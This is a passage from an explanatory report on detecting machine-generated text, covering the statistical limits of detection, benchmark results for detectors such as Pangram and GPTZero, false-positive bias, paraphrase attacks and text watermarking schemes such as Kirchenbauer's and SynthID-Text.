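Suppose a cue, such as a favourite phrase, appears in a post with probability 0.55 if a machine wrote it and 0.45 if a person did. The TV for a single post is 0.1, and a detector that looks for the cue has an AUROC of 0.55. Over 100 posts, a machine account averages 55 cues and a human account 45, each with a standard deviation of about five, and a detector that counts cues has an AUROC of about 0.92. Over 400 posts, the averages are 220 and 180, the standard deviation is only about ten, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Detection improves more slowly at a strict threshold. At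 a false positive rate of 1%, counting cues catches about a third of machine accounts after 100 posts and about 95% after 400.

Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling still holds here. It now depends on the TV between whole collections of posts, which in this example is about 0.68 for 100 posts and allows an AUROC of up to 0.95. As the number of posts grows, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast unless the two sources are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of posts needed for a given AUROC at roughly

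$$n\propto\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\text{AUROC}}$$

where TV is the distance for a single post. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the number of posts. (Fewer will do if some posts are unmistakable.)

In a test on real text, a simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so some of the gain may come from how the pairs were built or how the classifier was trained.

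### When the posts do not belong together

The reply works best for accounts and websites with a long record. It does little for a leaflet, an anonymous letter or the first post from a new account, where only a longer text would provide more evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* estimates that a detector based on average log-probability would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, though this is extrapolated from passages of 200 tokens or fewer.

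Sometimes there are plenty of texts but nobody knows which ones share a source. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, describe how Max Weiss used GPT-2 in 2019 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on a medical reform waiver. These made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments submitted. An official reading them would have had no obvious way to pool the 1,001 generated comments.

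A person may also use a model for only some of an account's posts. In the example above, if the model writes a fifth of them, the cue appears in 47% of the account's posts, against 45% for someone who uses no model. The distance falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so a moderator needs 25 times as many posts. Even then, the moderator can tell only that the account uses a model, not which posts the model wrote.

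Extra posts also help less when they are not independent. If an account publishes the same message 100 times, the moderator has only as much evidence as one post provides. Partial repetition also weakens detection. Suppose the 100 posts come in ten batches on ten topics, and the cue appears in every post of a batch or in none. The AUROC drops from 0.92 to about 0.67. A moderator who assumes independence and flags accounts with 58 or more cues expects about 1% false positives but gets 26%. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent texts, and the number of texts required grows with the size of the batches and the strength of the dependence. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that false positives clustered on particular websites, apparently because the detector reacted to site templates, so 100 pages from one site might repeat a single mistake.

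Flagging an account as soon as one post looks machine-written is not a solution. With a 1% false positive rate per post, this rule wrongly flags 63% of human accounts after 100 independent posts, and nearly all of them eventually.

Chen and Wang's alternative starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each new post, the program also draws a text from a pool of human writing, scores both and bets part of the stake on the difference:

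$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left(1-\theta_t\left[\phi(x_t)-\phi(y_t)\right]\right)$$

W is the stake, φ the detector's score, x the text from the pool, y the new post and θ the size and direction of the bet, which the program adjusts as it goes. The program declares the source a machine if the stake reaches 100. If the account's posts and the pool have the same average score, the bets are fair, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the program runs.

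The condition about average scores is demanding. A person whose style differs from the pool's violates it, and with enough posts the program will almost certainly flag them. This applies even if their writing looks less like a machine's than the pool's does, because the program can bet in either direction.

### Editing a text past detection

More evidence helps only while some difference remains, and editing can remove it. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact point where this happens in a simplified model of language. Each word depends on a fixed number of earlier words, and an editor replaces a share ε of the machine's words. For a given human writer, take the word and context where the machine's probability exceeds the writer's by the largest factor. Let r be that factor for the writer who comes closest to the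 machine. Detection can become impossible once

$$\varepsilon\ge 1-\frac{1}{r}$$

If r is 1.25, replacing as few as 20% of the words can give the edited text exactly the same distribution as that person's writing, and longer text is then no easier to detect. With less editing, a suitable test's error rates fall towards zero as the text gets longer.

How worrying this is depends on r, which nobody knows for real models. A single giveaway can make r large. If a model is ten times as likely as any person to use some word in a given place, the editor has to replace 90% of the text. The result also assumes that the editor makes the best possible replacements, whereas someone tidying up a draft would probably leave more traces.

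### Capping false positives

Several newer methods limit how often a detector flags human text as machine-written, though the detector may then miss many machine texts. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, which needs only human texts for calibration. For example, an operator who wants at most 1% false positives scores 999 human texts, sorts them from least to most machine-like and sets the threshold at the 990th. A new human text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is 10 in 1,000.

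The argument makes no assumptions about how the detector works, so it also holds for a detector that assigns random scores, which would catch only 1% of machine texts. To catch more, Zhu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. In their own collection, at a target of 0.5% false positives, this raised the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 84%.

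The guarantee also depends on passage length. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, a Binoculars threshold set for 5% false positives on 200-token passages wrongly flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. The same procedure with average log-probability flagged only 1%, because short human passages scored lower. Separate thresholds by length brought the average false-positive rate to 5% at every length tested. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught only 11% of machine passages at ten tokens and 59% at 200.

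An operator's actual false-positive rate also depends on which calibration texts are used, because the guaranteed rate is an average over possible collections. With 100 human passages and a 5% target, the actual rate for the log-probability detector mostly fell between 2% and 10%. With 1,500 passages, it stayed between about 4% and 6%.

### When the human texts change

All these guarantees lapse under distribution shift, for example when an operator calibrates on newspaper articles and then screens forum posts. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, show how much can go wrong:

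$$\text{false positive rate}\le \alpha+\text{TV}(\text{old human texts},\ \text{new human texts})$$

Here α is the target rate, and the distance is between two kinds of human writing. If the distance is 0.1, a target of 1% can become an actual rate of 11%. An operator would have to know the distance to use the formula, and cannot determine it from a small sample of new texts.

Calibrating a detector on a mix of texts does not ensure that its false-positive rate meets the target for each kind of text. With 50-token passages and a 5% target, one detector in *How Short Is Too Short?* wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. Zhou and colleagues therefore calibrate separately for eight kinds of writing and ask the user to choose one. If the user doesn't know which to choose, their program applies the most cautious of the eight calibrations. On human texts from RAID,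 a collection not used for calibration, targets of 1%, 5% and 10% gave false-positive rates of 0.7%, 5.0% and 12.7%. These results are encouraging for one change of material, but they do not restore the guarantee. At the 1% target, the detector caught 45% of GPT-4's texts.

Differences between people are harder to deal with than differences between genres. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how detectors score human text, that recalibration cannot equalise false positive rates between groups of writers if it ignores who the writers are. Recalibrating moves the threshold but does not change how texts are ranked. If one group's writing ranks as more machine-like, that group will have a higher false positive rate at any useful threshold.

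*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes the related argument that human diversity limits any detector that sees only one text, regardless of how good the language model is. Suppose a tenth of the people on a forum write just like the model. A detector that catches 90% of machine posts will also flag 90% of theirs, so its false positive rate across the forum is at least 9%. Chakraborty and colleagues argued instead that diversity helps detection, because a model can hardly match the whole range of human writing. Both arguments can be true, since a model may be easy to distinguish from people in general and still write exactly like some of them.

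The practical remedy is to test the detector on human texts from the setting where it will be used. Mandap and colleagues calculate that to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, an operator must test 2,995 independent human texts and get no false alarms.

### What theory cannot settle

No theorem gives the TV for a particular model, prompt and group of writers, and estimates from samples can be too low or too high. Sadasivan and colleagues' five groups of tokens can hide real differences. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compared sequences of words, and their estimate of the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six. But few six-word sequences recur in a sample of 500 passages, so two samples from the same writers would probably also appear very different by this measure.

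None of these results concerns whether text is true or offensive, and more text of the same kind would not settle whether a claim is true. The same sentence, "Polls close at noon today", may be true in one county and false in the next.

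## Benchmark tests of machine-writing detectors

In late 2026, writers still disagreed about whether origin detectors work. Brunella Tipismana Urbano wrote in the magazine *The Point* that it is now possible to detect most machine-generated text, and likened denying this to denying that vaccines exist. Owen (2026) highlighted the remark in *For now we do live in a world where it is possible*, on the journalism site Nieman Lab. Skai.gr's *Γιατί τα εργαλεία ανίχνευσης κειμένου από AI είναι καταδικασμένα* (2026) (roughly, "Why AI text detection tools are doomed"), a Greek version of a *Washington Post* article, takes the opposite view. It argues that people are picking up the habits of language models, such as a fondness for "delve" and "meticulous", while the models keep improving, so human and machine prose may become very hard to tell apart.

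There is some evidence that writing styles are converging. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* describes a study of more than 880,000 Reddit posts, news articles and academic texts, in which writing style became less varied as language models spread. However, some of those texts may be machine-written, which would reduce the variation even if people had not changed how they write.

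The total variation results show that the distance between human and machine writing limits how well any detector can work. The detection company Pangram nevertheless denies that a shrinking distance matters. Its *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* argues that a model's output will always cluster together, like the work of a single author. This amounts to a prediction that the distance will stay large.

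Tests can show how well detectors perform now. Companies advertise near-perfect accuracy for their detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists advertised figures of 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for its competitor GPTZero. However, Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida and his co-authors concluded that current detectors are neither effective nor robust, according to the university (2026).

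### Results under favourable conditions

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports some of the best independent results. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. For each passage, four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length. They then tested three commercial detectors and one free one on all the texts. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5, as a range across the four models.

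| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Originality.ai's worst result, for Claude Opus 4, is mostly due to the threshold. The detector often gave machine-written novels low scores, but it scored human novels even lower. Jabarian and Imas also calculated the threshold that best separated human from machine texts in each genre, which was 0.0032 for novels. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of machine texts in any genre. But Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

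The free detector did so badly because its developers had trained it on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. It does not represent newer free detectors well. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909. ImBD, a free detector, tied with Originality.ai at 0.897, ahead of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

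Short passages were harder to classify. About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words, and on these Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, but no blogs or news. GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.3% of these reviews, respectively, and also missed many more machine texts than Pangram did. Originality.ai did not score some passages because of their length. If 2% of a forum's posts are machine-written and a detector has a false positive rate of 2%, about half or more of its flags will be wrong.

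Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine passage through a commercial rewriting service advertised as making text look human. Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer passages and most of the shorter ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of longer passages and up to 21% of shorter ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. Cost is unlikely to stop a platform from using such tools, since screening a million posts at Pangram's average price for the short passages ($0.0016 each) would cost about $1,600.

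Two other tests of the same products agree with these results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts from the RAID collection, or on texts from three recent models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors on real application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, when hardly any applicant could have had a model write one. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI".

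A detector that flags none of 200 human-written texts could still have a false positive rate as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). If it flags none of 1,992, the upper limit is 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas report that Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' texts when they capped its false positive rate at 0.01%. However, a single false positive among their 1,992 human-written passages would be a rate of 0.05%, so the cap meant only that Pangram wrongly flagged none of them.

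### Text that a model has edited

In the tests so far, models wrote whole passages. People often ask a model to improve something they have written, and detectors have much more trouble with the result.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tests Pangram on abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed many that a language model had rewritten. The share it missed ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and was about a third in the life sciences and the physical sciences. These figures favour Pangram, because an abstract counted as missed only if Pangram labelled it "fully human-written", not if it chose the intermediate label "AI-assisted". The miss rate also depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten the abstract.

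On these figures, a flag is strong evidence that a model rewrote an abstract, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a person wrote it. Suppose models rewrote 2,000 of 10,000 health science abstracts. Pangram would flag about 1,096 of the rewritten abstracts and one or two of the human ones, so nearly every flag would be right. But an editor who used the share of flagged abstracts to estimate how common rewriting is would get 11% instead of 20%.

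Wikipedia has a similar problem. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-BENCH*, point out that most benchmarks use prompts such as "Write an article about machine learning", whereas Wikipedia's editors use models for narrower jobs. They had six models produce 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese for four such jobs:

- writing the opening paragraph of a section from source material
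- continuing a paragraph that a person had begun
- summarising an article
- rewriting a slanted sentence in neutral language

They then tested 12 detectors. Accuracy was lower than on generic text, by up to 32% for likelihood tests, 20% for ready-made detectors and 10% for classifiers they had trained on the same kind of text. The paper's abstract gives the average loss as 10–40%. The theory predicts this loss, because a model that has to work from given material produces text closer to what a person would write. In the extreme case, an editor asks a model to neutralise "The brilliant mayor opened the bridge" and gets "The mayor opened the bridge". No detector could tell that a machine had made the change, and few readers would want it flagged.

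Classifiers trained on text from these specific tasks could also recognise generic machine-written articles, even on other kinds of material, but classifiers trained on generic articles could not recognise text from the specific tasks. Quaremba and colleagues found that the classifiers trained on generic articles relied on superficial quirks of model output.

One possible solution is to give detectors a third category for human text that a model has polished, expanded or condensed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors in *DETECTRL-X*, both on this three-way choice and on the usual choice between human and machine. They scored detectors by macro F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores. With two equally common categories, flipping a coin scores 50% and giving every text the same label scores 33%.

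The best three-way detector in the study, a classifier built on the language model mDeBERTa, scored 96.8% on texts like those in its training data. On subjects it had not seen in training, it scored 79.2%, while the two-way version scored 96.0%. On passages of 64 tokens, roughly the length of a long social media post, the three-way score was about 66%. Detectors seem to need longer texts and more familiar material to tell polished human writing from machine writing than to tell purely human writing from machine writing.

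### Unfamiliar writers and styles

Detectors can also fail because of who wrote the human texts. Stowe and Patil found that each of 15 free detectors did poorly on at least one standard test set. They also tested these detectors, along with several classifiers they had trained themselves, on three new collections of human writing: 1,630 pieces of creative fiction, 5,000 persuasive essays by school pupils, and the combined posts of 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. The X texts averaged only 26 words. The table shows how often seven of the 27 systems wrongly flagged the new human texts, and what share of machine texts they caught in the earlier tests.

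| Detector | Fiction wrongly flagged | School essays wrongly flagged | X posts wrongly flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (one version) | 25% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| BiScope (trained on essays) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| DeTeCtive (trained on MAGE) | 42% | 12% | 68% | 83% |
| RADAR | 82% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| RoBERTa (trained on H3C+) | 47% | 31% | 0% | 83% |
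| RoBERTa (trained on RAID) | 68% | 96% | 85% | 91% |

MAGE and H3C+, like RAID, are collections of labelled texts. None of the 27 systems correctly labelled more than 80% of the new human texts and more than 80% of the machine texts. Most of the detectors that rarely flagged human texts rarely flagged anything. The last two rows show the same type of classifier trained on different data; one flagged none of the X users, while the other flagged 85% of them. Stowe and Patil left out commercial products, so these results don't contradict Pangram's low rates. They show the errors a moderator could get by downloading a free detector and running it on new material without testing it first.

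A change of style can reverse which features of a text suggest machine writing. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) paired literary and blog texts with machine imitations of them. Detectors became unstable on these texts, and their results were often the reverse of those on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues attributed this to features that flip in this way, which they call inverted features. For example, if a detector treats plain wording as a sign of a machine, and a model exaggerates the style of an ornate novelist, the novelist's own text will look more machine-written than the imitation. Their diagnostic method looks for inverted features to predict how a detector's performance will change, and its predictions had an 85% correlation with the actual changes.

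Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* that classifiers did well on complex text but were especially likely to misclassify easy-to-read text. In some styles, they did no better than guessing.

Disinformation on social media is often short and easy to read. In *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) tested detectors on short, news-like posts that a moderately skilled influence operation might produce. They judged that neither likelihood tests nor trained classifiers were ready for use on such posts. The likelihood tests did not perform as earlier benchmarks had suggested, and they were very sensitive to the model's sampling temperature. This test is the closest of those covered here to the threat that detectors are meant to counter, but a 2024 test provides little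 evidence about the commercial detectors of 2026.

### Other languages

Most benchmarks are in English, a serious gap when influence operations target people in many languages. Wu and colleagues' collection has 3.46 million texts, spread evenly over English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Four commercial models generated the machine texts, and the collection included news, novels, academic writing and general web text.

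Detectors' scores depended less on the language than on whether it was in their training data. The mDeBERTa classifier scored above 99% in each of the eight languages when trained on all of them. Averaged over four representative detectors, scores ranged only from 80.5% in Russian to 85.6% in Arabic.

When Wu and colleagues tested detectors on languages missing from their training data, the mDeBERTa classifier still averaged 97.6%, but BiScope fell from 92.9% to 79.9%. Likelihood tests lost about 17% when transferred to Arabic, Russian or Chinese, and the three-way mDeBERTa classifier fell by about 21 points on average. An operator who works in a language that the detector's developers neglected may therefore have an advantage without trying to evade detection. The advantage would presumably be greater in languages with few speakers online, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

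### What paraphrase does to the scores

Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewording and restructuring machine text could sharply reduce detection while keeping the meaning, as Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) recount in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*. RAID, a very large benchmark released the following year, includes paraphrased and otherwise altered texts, but only in English.

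Wu and colleagues have since measured the effect in eight languages. They applied four kinds of paraphrase and, separately, added small character errors resembling typos. The table gives macro F1 for the two-way task.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.96% | 73.4% | 98.3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.95% | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| BiScope | 92.9% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
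| GECScore | 83.2% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Binoculars | 75.9% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2% | 42.9% | 30.9% |

Paraphrasing cut the average score of the first three detectors, which are trained on labelled text, by 28.1 points. The other three, which rely on statistical measures of the text, all ended up close to chance or below it. At thresholds set for 1% false positives, the mDeBERTa classifier fell from 99.5% to 63.9%.

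Surprisingly, the three-way version of that classifier had a score that fell less, from 96.8% to 85.3%. Its training data included human text that a model had polished or condensed, which may have helped it detect rewording by a model.

In a much smaller test, Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 machine texts through a commercial paraphrasing service and mixed them with 201 human texts. F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.55 for Binoculars, from 0.76 to 0.66 for a RoBERTa classifier, and from 0.72 to 0.67 for a simple method based on features such as word length, punctuation and variation in sentence length. Combining all three gave the best results before and after paraphrasing, but the combined score still fell from 0.81 to 0.67. The scores before paraphrasing seem to come from a larger set of texts, so the change of sample may explain part of each drop. The paper's discussion describes RoBERTa as almost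 unaffected, although its table shows a loss of about ten points.

Rewriting machine text does not always help an adversary evade detection. The best evidence is Pangram's results with the rewriting service in Jabarian and Imas's test. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, also found that a RoBERTa classifier still caught 95% of machine texts after a model had repeatedly rewritten them. However, at the same threshold it flagged 76.3% of human scientific abstracts, so it was flagging most formal prose regardless of who wrote it. They also report a perfect area under the curve, which would mean that some threshold separates human and machine texts without error, but they could not find one that worked well.

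### Searching a log of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence against paraphrasing that does not depend on style. A company that runs a language model records everything the model generates. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company's software searches the record for the outputs closest to it in meaning and flags the text if one is close enough. A paraphrase changes the words but has to keep the meaning to serve its purpose, so the search should still find the original output.

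Only the company that ran the model can search the log, so a moderator who doesn't know which model wrote a post would have to ask every company. If a propagandist downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, there is no log. Keeping everything that users generate also puts their privacy at risk.

False matches become more likely as the log grows. If a human text had a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally matching any given output, and the comparisons were independent, about 1% of human texts would match something in a log of 10 million outputs. With 100 million outputs, nearly 10% would. The company could require a closer match, but it would then miss more paraphrases. Short posts about the same news event are especially likely to match by accident, because there are few ways to announce when the polls close.

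A correct match may also be misleading. If a person writes an article and asks a model to fix the commas, the log will contain an almost identical text, and the search will find it. The company could avoid mistaking the article for machine writing by storing the user's request along with the output, but this would reduce users' privacy further.

### Who is wrongly accused

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between groups of people. The best-known example is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which detectors on average wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers. The writer Janelle Shane concluded from the study that a student who used AI to reword an essay would be less likely to get into trouble than one who had never used it (Fortune, 2023). Shane advised against using detectors for anything important.

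Those detectors are now out of date, and later results are more mixed. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection systems on student essays for bias by gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and English-learner status. Most of the biases varied between systems, but essays by English learners were more likely to be labelled machine-generated, especially if the student was not White. Essays by economically disadvantaged students were less likely to be labelled machine-generated. Human judges were bad at the task but showed no significant bias on any of these attributes.

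These findings do not show that detectors consistently penalise disadvantaged writers, and one detector's biases may not match another's. A platform therefore has to test its detector on the groups of people who use the platform, and it cannot fix the biases by raising the threshold for everyone.

A dispute in October 2026 shows what such a test might look like. Timi Olagunju had argued that detectors are biased against African writers, who learn to write careful, grammatical English. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles from the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, but the share it flagged rose steeply among later articles. This is good evidence against a large bias against that publication's writers, although a false positive rate of up to 2% would be compatible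 with the result. Pangram may also have been trained on the older articles, an objection Cremieux anticipated and tried to answer.

Even rare errors can harm the people concerned. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged a writing sample that she says was entirely her own work. She has since changed her style. If many writers do the same, detectors will start to change the human prose they use as a standard.

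### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the tests are set side by side. These are three results for the same company's detector, though not necessarily for the same version of it:

| Test of Pangram | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: whole passages by four models | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7% |
| *Synthetic Sources?*: whole texts by three newer models | 0 of 200 | 0% |
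| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*: human abstracts rewritten by models | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5–45.2% |

The false positive rates agree closely, but the miss rates differ because the language models wrote whole articles in some tests and edited abstracts in others. In these tests, Pangram detected whole articles well but missed a third of the edited abstracts. The choice of detector matters at least as much as the type of text. Most of the worst results in this section come from free detectors, while the studies with the best results used commercial ones.

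Text length can also change a detector's result. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes testing an old essay after a reader accused him of using AI in it. Pangram labelled a section of about 300 words "100% AI" with high confidence, but it labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, 100% human with high confidence. It also did not flag the section as AI when he split it into smaller pieces. These labels cannot all be right, but this is a single case, and only deBoer knows for certain how he wrote the essay.

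A detector's threshold and labels also affect its error rates. In the study of admissions essays, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the study counted both "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as signs of AI. Pangram's rate also rose a lot when "mixed" labels counted. Schools and websites that want to catch AI-edited text will be tempted to count "mixed" labels, but they will accuse more innocent people if they do.

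The remaining difference lies in the human texts, which are all old because researchers need to be sure that people wrote them. Jabarian and Imas's texts are from before 2020, Wu and colleagues' are from before 2022, and the admissions essays are from before ChatGPT. If people now write more like language models, detectors will wrongly flag today's writing more often, but these tests would not measure the change. They therefore cannot settle the argument about convergence. Settling it would require new texts written under observation.

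An expert interviewed by the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, thought that a detector like Pangram could give a good overview of how much of a newsroom's output is machine-written. But he was "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases, where even a very low error rate means that some people will be falsely accused. The abstracts suggest that overviews can also mislead, because a detector that misses nearly half of the edited texts will make editing look much rarer than it is.

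### Adversaries who adapt

A detector's average score on a benchmark may be a poor guide to how much propaganda it will catch, because the benchmark's texts don't change in response to the detector. A propagandist whose posts keep disappearing can change models, instructions or style until the posts stay up. The posts that reach the public are then the ones that the detector handles worst.

Averages over several kinds of alteration are misleading because an adversary who found the most damaging one would have no reason to use the others. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of eight alterations, the mean score of four detectors ranged from 39% to 58%, depending on the alteration. Shportko and Verbitsky acknowledge that the single service they tested may not show how much damage paraphrase can do.

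Defenders adapt as well, and retraining a detector may restore its lost accuracy. Jabarian and Imas expect the arms race to continue and do not expect their own results to last. They recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks, so that platforms can reset their thresholds before abuse becomes widespread. An audit still needs texts of known origin. On a live platform, nobody can count the machine-written posts that a detector missed without another way to identify them, such as a model developer's records or an investigation of the accounts.

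## Hidden marks placed in text by developers

Origin detectors look for traces that a language model leaves by accident, but the company that runs the model can also add a trace on purpose. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, which readers don't notice but software with the right key can find. It uses no hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting.

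### A key, a split vocabulary and a count

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. For each new word, a program does the following:

1. It combines a secret key with the previous word to produce a number.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into favoured and disfavoured words, here half and half. The split looks random, but the same key and the same previous word always produce the same one.
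3. It multiplies the odds of the favoured words, relative to the disfavoured ones, by a fixed factor.
4. It draws a word from the adjusted probabilities.

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", the favoured half after "for" might include "the" and "that" but not "all" or "your". A factor of 7.4, one of the settings Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, would then raise the combined chance of "the" and "that" from 41% to 84%. The split depends on the preceding word, so the text as a whole does not overuse any particular word.

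When the next word is almost certain, the model will usually pick it even if it falls in the disfavoured half. For example, if "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack", being in that half still leaves it with at least a 93% chance. This keeps the text sensible, but such predictable words provide very little evidence of a watermark.

The checker needs the text and the key, but not the language model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured words, G. Someone writing without the key will hit a favoured word about half the time, so among T words the count should be close to T/2. The z-score measures how far it is from that, in standard deviations:

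$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

An unmarked 200-word text is expected to contain 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 favoured words has a z-score of (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.2. Fewer than two unmarked texts in 100,000 would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which requires at least 129 favoured words out of 200 and gives a false positive rate of about 0.003%.

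Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which a small open model generated from news prompts. The passages contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the checker detected 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were very predictable, typically because the model had reproduced memorised text. When they excluded the most predictable quarter of passages, the checker detected all the rest.

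The main advantage of a watermark is its low false positive rate. Among the 980,000 human posts in the earlier example, a watermark test would raise about 30 false alarms instead of 9,800, if the posts were long enough to test. The rate can also be calculated from the key, so nobody has to estimate it from human writing that may not resemble the texts under test. A non-native speaker's plain style, which has misled some detectors, has no connection with the key. The engineer Sean Goedecke similarly argues that people are much more likely to write like Claude, Anthropic's model, by accident than to reproduce a watermark by accident.

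Repetition is an exception. If the key happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 40 times will contain 40 favoured words because of that one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of words only once.

### What editing does to the count

Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key changes 50 of the 200 words, chosen at random. Each replacement has an even chance of being a favoured word. Each change also alters the split for the next word, so a position keeps its original evidence only if its word and the one before it are both unchanged. That is true of about 56% of positions (0.75 × 0.75). The surplus of 30 favoured words shrinks to about 17 and the z-score falls to 2.4, well below the threshold.

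Some schemes base the split on several preceding words, which makes accidental repeats rarer but the watermark more fragile. With four preceding words, a position survives only if all five words do, which happens 24% of the time. The surplus is then about 7 and the z-score about 1.

Longer texts can undergo more editing before the watermark becomes undetectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them favoured, and an adversary who knows the whole scheme and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way. Each change can remove at most two favoured tokens, so at least 600 remain and the z-score is still at least 6.3.

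### How SynthID-Text differs

Watermarks that raise the odds of some words slightly alter the model's output. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, has a mode that avoids this by changing only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the idea to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The game is no different for them, but someone who knows pi could work out from their moves that the rolls came from it.

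SynthID-Text chooses each word by a tournament. In Anthropic's example of a low-stakes choice, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A model might give each word a probability of one half. SynthID-Text draws two candidates using the model's probabilities, so it may draw the same word twice. The key and the preceding words determine whether each word scores 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie is settled at random.

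If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 75%. After other words the scores may be the other way round, and then "grey" has the 75% chance. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still comes up half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the winning words have a score of 1 more often than chance would predict, and a checker with the key can detect that. For one round with two candidates, the average score is

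$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}\left(1-\sum_v p(v)^2\right)$$

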